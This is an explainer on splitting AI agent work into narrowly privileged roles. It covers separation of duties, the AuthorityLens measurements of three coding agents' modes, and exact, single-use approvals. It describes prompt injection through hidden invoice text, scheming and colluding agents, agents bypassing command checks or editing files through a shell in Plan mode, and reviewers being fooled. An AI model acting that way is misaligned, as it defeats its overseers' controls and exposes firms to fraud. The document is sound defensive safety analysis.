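# Dividing AI work among narrowly privileged roles as a safety measure

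## What it means to divide AI work among limited roles

Dividing AI work among limited roles means splitting a job among several AI agents and letting each one see and do only what its part requires. This is meant to keep any one agent from causing serious harm alone, whether through a mistake, an outsider's interference or aims of its own. The method comes from two older practices. Computer engineers have restricted what programs can reach since at least the 1970s, and businesses have for much longer had one employee order goods and another pay for them.

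An agent here is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running programs, changing files or sending payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it with one of the available tools, observes the result and plans again. Software around the model turns its output into actions, so developers can set limits in that software that hold regardless of what the model writes.

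A privilege is permission to read something, change something or make a binding decision, and a role is a defined job with its own set of privileges. A principal is the human or AI that holds the privileges. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), an early tutorial on computer security, defined the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Accountability matters when several agents have handled one payment and somebody has to find out which of them made a mistake.

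A limit on an AI agent is firmer when the agent's environment enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's instructions. An agent told not to make payments may still have access to the payment tool. A sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach regardless of what it tries, removes that access. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance lists relying on prompts instead of "hard authorization boundaries" as a common mistake. One reason instructions are not enough is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the agent will read and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

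### An example: paying suppliers

A firm that buys from a few hundred suppliers and lets AI agents pay the invoices could give one agent the mailbox, the purchase records and the bank login. It could instead divide the work among five agents.

| Role | Reads | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Incoming invoices | Fill in a form: supplier, order number, amount, bank account | See company records or reach the bank |
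| Preparer | The form, purchase orders, delivery records, supplier list | Draft a payment | Approve a payment or reach the bank |
| Approver | The draft and the same company records | Approve or reject | Edit a draft or reach the bank |
| Executor | Approved drafts | Send the payment | Draft or approve |
| Auditor | Invoices, logs, bank statements | Report discrepancies to a person | Change anything |

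An ordinary program, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts. When a bill arrives for forty office chairs, the reader copies the details into the form. The preparer checks that the firm ordered forty chairs, that the warehouse received forty, and that the bank account matches the one on the supplier list, then drafts the payment. The approver independently checks the payment against the records, and the executor sends the money. At the end of the month, the auditor matches the bank statement against the invoices. A human employee keeps the supplier list, and none of the agents can change it.

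### Least privilege

The table follows a rule that Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. The rule is one of eight design principles in their tutorial, which *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces to a 1974 article by Saltzer on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason for the designer to look again.

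In practice, an agent's privileges tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because the first use only involves reading. When the workflow expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the agent also needs write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to the supplier example. An organisation gives one procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alert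 goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

Least privilege alone would not have protected that organisation. Even the minimum privileges for paying suppliers include reading the invoice, approving the payment and sending the money. The rule has little effect until somebody divides the job into smaller ones.

### Separation of duties

The work is divided according to separation of duties, the rule that a sensitive task must require two or more participants. Accountants commonly distinguish four functions: authorising a transaction, recording it, holding the asset and reconciling the records afterwards. They try to keep any one person from performing more than one. Four of the agents match these functions: the approver authorises, the preparer records, the executor holds the money and the auditor reconciles. The reader is separate for a different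 reason. The text of an invoice can take control of the agent that reads it, so the firm wants that agent to have almost no privileges.

The rule is still official doctrine for human staff. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, known in US federal agencies as the Green Book, gives segregation of duties its own heading among the control activities an agency should design. The current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026.

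According to Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, the idea first appeared in computer security in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, as "separation of privilege." Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects.

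In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney named two mechanisms at the heart of fraud and error control in commercial computing: well-formed transactions, which keep a computer's records consistent with each other, and separation of duty. They argued for separation of duty on the grounds that a computer generally has no sensors to check its records against the world, so the records can be consistent even if the goods they list never arrived. If different people order the goods, confirm delivery and release the money, matching entries from each of them are indirect evidence that the records are accurate. Researchers held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

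Clark and Wilson implemented the rule by letting each user run only certain programs. This is static separation, in which an administrator decides in advance which roles conflict. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), objected that offices do not work this way. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When paperwork piles up, an idle purchasing officer will enter some invoices too. This is accepted, but the officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

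Nash and Poland proposed checking for conflicts on each item, a form of dynamic separation. A user may perform a step on an invoice if the user has authority for that type of step and has performed no other step on the same invoice. Each invoice carries a label with one slot per type of step. When somebody completes a step, the system writes that person's ID in the slot, and before allowing another step it checks that the ID is not already there. If someone alters the invoice, the system can clear the affected slots and require those steps to be repeated. During a lunch break, only one authorised person might be in the office, and a rule that stops all work until a colleague returns will lead people to borrow passwords. Nash and Poland therefore allowed a second person to redo and take over an earlier step, which frees the first person to do the later one.

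Fixed roles can also fail when a user's permissions change over time. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then revokes that permission and gives Bob permission to authorise payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now approve payment for his own order.

AI agents change the trade-off between the two methods. Idle officers and lunch breaks matter less when a firm can start another copy of an agent in seconds, so fixed roles are less inconvenient than in an office. But Bob's problem gets worse. Microsoft recommends granting higher privileges only for the duration of a workflow and then withdrawing them. This is sensible under least privilege, but it lets many agents take conflicting roles on the same invoice at different times unless the system also keeps a history for each invoice.

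The usefulness of that history depends on the IDs in it. Reid and colleagues want IDs that distinguish individual running copies of an agent, so that investigators can attribute each action. But two copies with different IDs will pass Nash and Poland's check as two different users, even if the same model runs both. That may be enough against a prompt injection, since the second copy has not read the poisoned invoice, but it is much less convincing if the problem is in the model.

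### What could go wrong, and what the roles promise

Needham's "accident, deception, or breach of trust" describes three of the threats to the payment system quite well. An agent can be careless, an outsider can deceive it, or it can betray the firm. The word "single" is difficult to apply to AI.

A careless agent makes mistakes or takes its instructions too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. In the supplier firm, the reader might misplace a decimal point and turn a bill for 1,250 dollars into one for 125,000. Dividing the work is meant to provide a second check before payment, and here it does, because the preparer can see that the amount doesn't match the purchase order. The check would fail if the preparer simply accepted the figure on the form.

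A compromised agent is one that an outsider has taken over or misdirected. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background that instructs any AI reading it to substitute a new bank account. If one agent does everything, it may send the money within a minute. If the roles are divided, the reader can only write a false account number on a form, and that number won't match the supplier list. Role separation helps most against this kind of compromise because the attacker must take over or fool several agents, most of which never see the attacker's text. This protection depends on the form carrying only data, not new instructions for the preparer.

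A scheming agent pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Privilege limits still constrain it, because it cannot use a bank login it does not have. But it can behave well for months and then exploit whatever discretion its role legitimately gives it. If nothing but the executor's own good conduct stops it from making unapproved payments, it can empty the account alone. The payment program therefore has to refuse any transfer that lacks a valid approval. The records need protection too, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs. With both measures in place, one scheming agent can still cheat within its own role, but it should need an accomplice or a colleague's mistake to steal much.

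If all five agents run on the same model and that model schemes, each agent already has accomplices in the other four. Collusion is cooperation between roles to defeat the purpose of separating them. Human employees also collude, as fraud statistics show, but each has to find a willing partner and risks exposure by asking. Reid and colleagues point out that many agents started from one specification can all carry the same flaw, which has no parallel in a workforce of independently minded employees. They add that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents.

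Some older safeguards against collusion are less effective when the workers are copies of one AI model. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device for authenticating bank instructions, several thousand of which were in use by 1990. Every instruction needed approval from one officer on a "Green" team and one on a "Yellow" team, and management activated only one or two officers per team each day to impede collusion. A firm can also choose its AI agents anew each day, but if they are copies of one model, the candidates are all identical.

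Role separation therefore offers the least protection against this threat. It still forces the agents to coordinate, which may leave traces for a person to find. Whether they would cooperate at all is disputed, and Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI from task-limited systems rests partly on the view that developers can prevent such cooperation.

### Who recommends it now

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published in May 2026 tells developers to "codify separation of duties" through roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator (the agent that acts). It calls for clear boundaries between roles and expiry dates on any authority that one agent delegates to another. It says that moderate-stakes actions should need approval from several agents, that high-stakes actions should also need a human's approval, and that agents must not change their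 own privileges. But it would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now, which seems to rule out most of the supplier example. On 24 July 2026, the Directorate urged organisations to read the guidance again.

The agencies also warn that when planning, retrieval and execution agents with narrow scopes together approve a wrong payment, it is hard to tell which one caused the error, because the logs are fragmented and no agent had all the information. Their approval rule is based on the number of agents and doesn't require them to run on different models, so five copies of one model would satisfy it.

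Microsoft's July guidance focuses more on how to define the roles, and recommends building them around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams or departments. When a workflow involves both gathering evidence and fixing what it reveals, Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with an extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes privileges. It also warns that several "reasonable" roles can combine into a high-impact chain of actions, and advises firms to analyse permissions in aggregate.

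Li and colleagues had already shown why that analysis is hard. They define the goal as ensuring that no group of *k* − 1 users together holds all the permissions for a task that should need at least *k* users. Administrators usually pursue this goal indirectly, by declaring that nobody may hold certain pairs of roles. A computer can quickly check whether such declarations are followed, but they achieve nothing if one role already contains every permission the task needs. Deciding whether a set of declarations secures the goal is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although standard solvers for related logic problems often work well in practice.

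In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list separation of duties, "so that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action", among the human practices that organisations can extend to AI agents without reinventing them. Yet the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which summarises the report for businesses, starts from the premise that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable.

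Their example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Nobody had hijacked the agents, and the error did not require any of them to be scheming. They were not working under strict role separation, so the episode is weak evidence against dividing privileges. It shows how a false record can mislead every agent that relies on it. In the supplier firm, the preparer and the approver rely on the same purchase and delivery records.

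Few organisations have tested any of this. Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that, as of mid-2026, firms had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exceptions were coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task, and some customer-facing systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist, often with only one active at a time.

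## Counting how many participants must act together

The supplier firm has five agents, but only the preparer, the approver and the executor are needed to move its money. The auditor acts only after the money has moved. The reader isn't needed either, unless the firm's software rejects drafts that aren't based on a form, because the preparer could draft a payment for an invoice that never arrived. If the payment program sends transfers without checking for an approval, the executor can move the money alone. A diagram of the system would show five agents in all of these cases, so it wouldn't show how many must act together.

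In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of count into a measure of agent systems. They define authority as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources. For each outcome, such as a payment reaching a supplier's account, they look for the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but not if any member is missing. The preparer, the approver and the executor form one. Adding the auditor makes the group no longer minimal, because the other three can make the payment without the auditor. An outcome can have several minimal sufficient coalitions. For example, if the firm runs two executors, there is one coalition with each.

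The firm's orchestrator is ordinary software, not a principal, so it belongs to no coalition. An AI model in the same job could be a principal, and a powerful one. The count is the size of the smallest coalition in any situation that the system's settings allow. If the preparer may approve payments whenever the approver is offline, the count for a payment is two, even on days when all five agents are running.

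### The three measures

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose system might do, so Chen and colleagues start from a fixed list of outcomes, which they call a portfolio. A very short one for the supplier firm, counting only the agents, could look like this:

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Fewest principals |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Preparer, approver and executor together | 3 |
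| Read the purchase orders | Preparer alone; approver alone | 1 |
| Read the bank statements | Auditor alone | 1 |
| Delete the payment log | None | – |

System authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can achieve at all:

system authority = achievable outcomes ÷ listed outcomes = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

Authority separation is the number of principals that must act together, averaged over the achievable outcomes. If *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, then:

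authority separation = sum of *m*(*x*) over achievable outcomes ÷ achievable outcomes = (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67

If the firm had given one agent the mailbox, the purchase records and the bank login, that agent could achieve the same three outcomes alone. System authority would still be 0.75, but authority separation would be 1. Chen and colleagues use a bank to show that the two measures can change independently. A case handler with no access to payments cannot compensate a client. Giving the handler that access raises system authority. Requiring a second person to approve each payment then raises authority separation without changing system authority.

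Principal authority is a score for each participant. For every outcome, take the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes principal *p* and call its size *d*(*p*, *x*). The principal earns 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) for that outcome, or nothing if no such coalition exists:

principal authority of *p* = sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all listed outcomes ÷ listed outcomes

The preparer scores 1/3 for payments and 1 for reading purchase orders, which gives (1/3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.33. The approver also scores 0.33, the auditor 0.25, the executor 0.08 and the reader 0. The single agent with all the access would score 0.75.

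Chen and colleagues deliberately designed these scores not to add up to a fixed total. Suppose agent A can achieve an outcome alone, and agents B and C can also achieve it together. The Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit within a group, gives A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Principal authority gives A 1 and the others 1/2 each. A doesn't lose power when others gain it, so a safety measure shouldn't lower A's score when they do.

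### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, which write and run code on a user's computer. Each product has several modes that differ in what the agent may do and when it must ask permission. The portfolio contains 599 outcomes in 46 categories, from reading a file of credentials to deploying software. Each outcome specifies a result that any tool may produce. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

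For each configuration, the researchers read the product's source code to find possible routes to an outcome, then tested operations in simulated environments with synthetic data. They supplied the approvals as fixed inputs, so the study measures whose approval an outcome needed but not how well anyone would have reviewed it.

| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Not achievable | System authority | Authority separation |
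|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Codex Auto (same figures) | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and OpenCode Plan (same figures) | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
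| Gemini Auto-edit with Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan with Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that Codex can already achieve in its approval modes. The larger change is that the main agent no longer needs a second principal for any outcome. In the approval modes, 279 of the 597 outcomes require one, which is the user in Ask mode and an AI reviewer in Auto mode. Removing this requirement raises the main agent's principal authority from (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764 to 1.

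The AI reviewer in Auto mode scores 0.457, which is more than its approvals alone would give it. It can also run commands and achieve 134 of the outcomes by itself. Most of these involve only reading, but 27 change something, such as the state of an open database transaction, even though the reviewer's file access is read-only. The supplier firm's approver has no such powers.

OpenCode's Plan mode is for planning changes before making them, and it blocks the agent's file-editing tool. Yet Plan and Build achieve the same 537 outcomes, and one agent is enough for each. The outcomes are the same because an agent in Plan mode can still use the shell, a text interface for running almost any program, including programs that edit files. According to OpenCode's documentation, Plan does not generally deny shell commands, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a separate study of coding agents' source code,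 also found that the planning agent keeps its shell. Gemini's Plan mode does remove the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Gemini's other modes add participants without removing routes. Default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Turning on Model Review adds an AI reviewer to nearly every route, on top of any confirmation the mode already requires. In Default mode, this raises authority separation from 1.857 to 2.837 without removing any outcomes. Eleven outcomes still need only one principal because the agent completes them before the review.

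Chen and colleagues also found that agents in Codex and OpenCode could sometimes avoid a check on commands. When they did, a second principal was still necessary only if a sandbox blocked the result. For the supplier firm, this is a reason to put the limit at the bank connection rather than have a program look for suspicious requests.

### Why extra agents usually replicate authority

Coding agents often start subagents to work on parts of a task. Chen and colleagues distinguish authority replication, in which a new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, from authority separation, in which the new agent's participation becomes necessary.

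The same distinction applies to the roles in the supplier firm. If the firm adds a second approver and the payment program requires both approvals, a payment needs four agents instead of three. If either approval is enough, a payment still needs three, and an attacker now has two approvers to try to fool.

Most of the subagents in the study were replicas. In Codex, every subagent has the same principal authority as the agent that started it, however many there are. In OpenCode's Build mode, all four kinds of subagent, including Explore, whose job is to look through code, match the main agent's score of 0.896. Gemini's subagents vary more. Its Generalist matches the main agent in the modes that include it. Its Investigator can only read and search, and scores 0.115 without Model Review. Its CLI Help agent scores zero.

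Part of the reason is how the products pass permissions to subagents. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents*, Codex gives subagents the user's current sandbox policy and reapplies permission choices made during the session, even if a subagent's own file sets different defaults. Users can still configure a custom agent as read-only. Similarly, in several of Claude Code's permissive modes, the parent's mode overrides the subagent's own permission setting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). These defaults are convenient because a subagent that lacks its parent's access may get stuck halfway through the job.

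According to OpenCode's documentation, a subagent uses its own configured permissions instead of a restricted copy of its parent's. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that the parent's prohibitions do carry over. But banning an editing tool achieves little if the subagent can edit files through a shell. Delegation can even reduce the number of participants an outcome requires, if an agent that needs the user's approval can hand the work to a subagent that doesn't.

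The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends narrowing permissions at each step of delegation and checking authorisation again at every privileged action. This limits the damage a compromised subagent can do, but it does not by itself create separation, because the parent keeps all its permissions. For example, Gemini's Investigator is a narrow role, but the main agent can read the same files without it. To create separation, the developer has to remove a permission from the parent when giving it to another agent.

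*L3M* (2026) presents a system for running agents in which a task can be set up to require more than one agent. An agent in L3M can grant permissions to its children but never to itself. In one example, one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it. L3M doesn't require this separation, so a developer could still give both jobs to one agent.

### Policies that require at least *k* people

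Security researchers studied the minimum number of participants a task requires long before AI agents existed. Li and colleagues start with the required number, *k*, and check whether any *k* − 1 people could complete the task together. Chen and colleagues describe their work as the inverse problem, finding the number that an existing system enforces.

In an example adapted from Clark and Wilson, buying goods needs four permissions: to place the order, record the invoice, confirm delivery and authorise payment. The organisation wants every purchase to involve at least three people, and it wants nobody to hold the permissions for both ordering and payment. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. The system meets the second requirement because neither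 of them can both order and pay, but it fails the first because together they hold all four permissions.

Li and colleagues fix this by restricting which roles one person can hold together. Nobody may hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, and nobody in finance may also hold a role that allows them to place orders. Under these rules, Alice would have to give up one of her jobs.

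Checking a *k*-person requirement directly is easy when *k* is two, because a computer can examine each person in turn. With 200 people, there are 19,900 pairs to check when *k* is three, and about 2.5 billion groups of five when *k* is six. Li and colleagues proved that the direct check is coNP-complete in general, as is verifying role-conflict rules. The supplier firm has five agents and *k* equal to three, so it has ten pairs to check.

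Verifying the rules is that hard even in arguably the simplest case, where every rule forbids one pair of roles and the policy requires only two people. Li and colleagues conclude that checking people directly has lower computational complexity when *k* is small. Rules have a practical advantage when staff change often, because an organisation needs to verify them again only when the roles change. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles.

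Tan and Ray (2025) showed in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* that the safety problem for next-generation access control is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Under further realistic assumptions, their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but its running time is close to the worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes, which are closely related to conflicting roles.

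Having many copies of an AI agent poses little problem for a direct check, which needs to consider only one of each kind, because a thousand subagents with identical permissions can cover nothing that one of them couldn't. A more serious problem is Li and colleagues' explicit assumption that having one permission never implies having another. This fails when an agent has a shell, since permission to use a shell can imply permission to edit files. OpenCode's planning agent is listed as lacking permission to edit ordinary files, and a check based on the list would accept that restriction as real. Chen and colleagues reached the right answer because they looked for any way to edit the file.

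### What the count leaves out

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as one principal, however careful or independent it is. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects how their results rank the products. Gemini's Yolo mode with Model Review has an authority separation of 1.993, higher than the 1.857 for Default mode without Model Review. Yet a person must confirm 473 outcomes in Default mode and only seven in Yolo mode with Model Review. Which is safer depends on how careful and independent the AI reviewer is compared with the person.

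Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so adding the person as a third principal would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

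Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. But the company also found that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but a user who approves everything out of habit still counts as a full participant.

An AI reviewer that catches obvious dangers may protect much less against a scheming agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewer in Codex's Auto mode, which sees only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as protection from scheming, because a scheming agent could make a request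 look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. The worker and the reviewer also still count as two participants when they run on the same model and share its faults.

A second participant adds even less if the first one controls it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that where agents can approve one another, formal separation turns into self-approval. Suppose the supplier firm's preparer could start its own approver and tell it what to approve. The approver would have its own identity, so a payment would still take three principals, but the preparer would in effect control two of them. Chen and colleagues generally treat starting an agent as preparation, so their count would not reveal that control. Codex avoids this problem by sending a subagent's requests to the same reviewer that handles the parent's.

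One remedy is to specify who must take part as well as how many. Wang and Li, computer scientists at Purdue University, studied how to enforce policies that do both. A firm could use such a policy to require that one of two approvers be a human or run on a different company's model, though it would still have to decide which differences between approvers matter.

The averages also depend on the outcomes listed and the weight given to each. Chen and colleagues weight all 599 outcomes equally, so choosing a colour for terminal text counts as much as reading a secret credential. They call this a convention for comparison and allow for other weights. In the supplier firm's short list, equal weights give the auditor, which can only read and report, three times the principal authority of the executor, which sends the money. For a firm deciding whether to trust the system with payments, the list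 of coalitions that can make a payment is more useful than any of the averages.

That list may be incomplete. The reported number of principals needed for each outcome is therefore an upper limit, since a route the researchers missed might need fewer. The numbers also apply only to the product versions the researchers examined in August 2026. An update that adds a new tool could let one principal cause an outcome that previously required two.

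Some harms are also easy to leave off a list because they consist of something not happening. Paying a supplier takes three agents, but any one of them can stop the payment by refusing to do its part. If the firm lists "suppliers go unpaid" as an outcome, the smallest coalition that can cause it has one member, and adding another mandatory approver gives one more agent that power.

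## Separating the agent that proposes an action from what approves and executes it

The supplier firm's count of three principals for a payment holds only if the executor must send exactly what the approver approved. If the payment program checks that an approval exists but not what it covers, the executor could use the approval for forty office chairs to send any amount to any account. The executor alone would then control where the money went, even though the approver had taken part.

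The firm can close this gap by having the payment program compare the approval with the transfer just before the money leaves. If the chairs cost 4,000 dollars, the payment would go like this:

1. The preparer drafts a payment with fixed fields: supplier, order number, amount, currency and bank account. The firm's software stores the draft and computes its digest, a short string derived from every character of the content. Changing 4,000 to 4,001 would produce a different digest.
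2. The approver reads the stored draft, not the preparer's summary of it, and compares it with the purchase and delivery records. If the draft is correct, the approver issues an approval containing the digest, the approver's ID and an expiry time.
3. The executor asks the payment program to make the transfer. The program computes the digest of what it is about to send and compares it with the digest in the approval. It also checks that the approval is still valid, that nobody has used it before, and that the preparer and the approver are different agents. If every check passes, it marks the approval as used and sends the money.
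4. The auditor matches each line of the bank statement to a draft and an approval, and reports any line that lacks one to a person.

The same sequence works for a computer command. One agent writes the command, another approves it, a program runs it, and an auditor reads the log.

Once the payment program makes all these checks, an AI executor has little left to decide, and the firm could replace it with ordinary software. The number of principals for a payment would fall to two, since ordinary software is not a principal. The firm would lose little, because the executor's job never included judging whether a payment was good.

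### Why an approval has to cover the exact content

Three agent products have shipped with flaws that let them run something other than what was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about these flaws, which the products' makers have since fixed. In 12, the product did something outside the approval even though nothing had changed since the approval, such as running an approved command in a different folder or on a different machine. In the other five, something did change, such as the contents of an approved script, and the approval remained valid. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they illustrate the kinds of failure but not how common each is.

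A payment is easier to specify exactly than a command. The amount and account number largely determine what a payment does. The effect of "run the monthly report script" depends on what the script contains at that moment, where it runs and which other programs it calls, none of which a digest of the command's text would capture.

Just before a payment is sent, it has to be checked against what the person approved. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with agents that pay through a web browser, where a malicious page can replace the recipient after a person clicks "approve". Its software records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request leaving the browser. If they differ, the software cancels the payment and shows the approval screen again.

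The content can also stay the same while the reason for approving it disappears. The firm might cancel the chairs an hour after the approver agreed to pay for them. The payment program therefore needs to check again that the order still stands, and Santos-Grueiro points out that checking such facts separately can fail. Suppose the approver approves a payment under version 7 of an order. The order changes to version 8, and the approver approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. If the program checks separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, although no active approval covers version 8. The program has to find a single approval that passes every check. This failure appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the advisories.

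Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a software framework for building agents, when the facts changed while an action was awaiting approval. Without a check at the point of execution, LangChain carried out all 28 actions that had lost their authorisation; with the check, it carried out none. In a separate speed test, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

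### Why an approval should work only once

If an approval has no limit on its use, an executor can pay for the chairs twice. A single-use token, a credential that proves the approval and stops working after one payment, isn't enough to prevent this, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. In their example, a user confirms a 500-dollar transfer, the software issues a token, and the transfer succeeds, but the message reporting its success gets lost. The agent tries again, and the software issues a new token based on the same confirmation. Another 500 dollars leaves the account, even though each token worked only once.

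This can happen without malice. Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement went missing and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, because every run in the study included an uncertain outcome.

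Their remedy is a permanent record of the user's confirmation, and every token for that confirmation must refer to it. Before contacting the bank, the software records that the payment is under way and gives it a reference number. If the bank doesn't answer, the software retries with the same number, and a bank that recognises the number returns the earlier result without paying again. If the bank ignores such numbers, the software can limit how often it starts a payment but can't guarantee that the money moves only once. An ordinary central ledger with the same records did as well as the researchers' design. If the firm orders forty more chairs next month at the same price, the approver confirms that payment separately, so the earlier record doesn't block it.

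*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such permissions, is stricter and treats an approval as used up even if the action fails. The supplier firm would have to ask the approver again after every network fault. This is safer than risking paying an invoice twice, but at a firm with an unreliable connection, the approver would soon spend much of its time approving the same invoices again.

### The precedent of OpenSSH

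Software engineers divided work this way inside single programs long before AI agents existed. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to other computers over a network. Its server needs the machine's highest privileges to check passwords and open sessions for users, but it also has to process data from strangers who haven't logged in. An error in the code that handles that data could give a stranger control of the machine.

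*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the server into an unprivileged process that handles the network traffic and a privileged process, the monitor, that performs the few operations that need special rights. Before login, the unprivileged process can see only an empty folder in which it can't create files. It has to send the monitor a request for anything more.

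The monitor accepts only the requests that make sense at the current stage of the connection. At first it accepts two, both for setting up encryption. Next it will check a user name, and only then a password. It accepts several types of request just once, and it shuts down if it receives a request out of turn. It also verifies the password itself instead of relying on the unprivileged process to do so. When that process needs something signed with the server's secret key, the monitor signs it and returns only the signature.

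After Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH, 67.7% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. They had to change about 2% of the existing lines and add new code equal to about 7%. Logging in without compression took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. They also found that the split would have contained all five known flaws they examined, each of which could have given an attacker full control of the machine. Some of these flaws were unknown when they wrote the code. From the line counts, they estimated that two thirds of future errors would not give an attacker extra privileges, but they called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes errors are spread evenly through the code.

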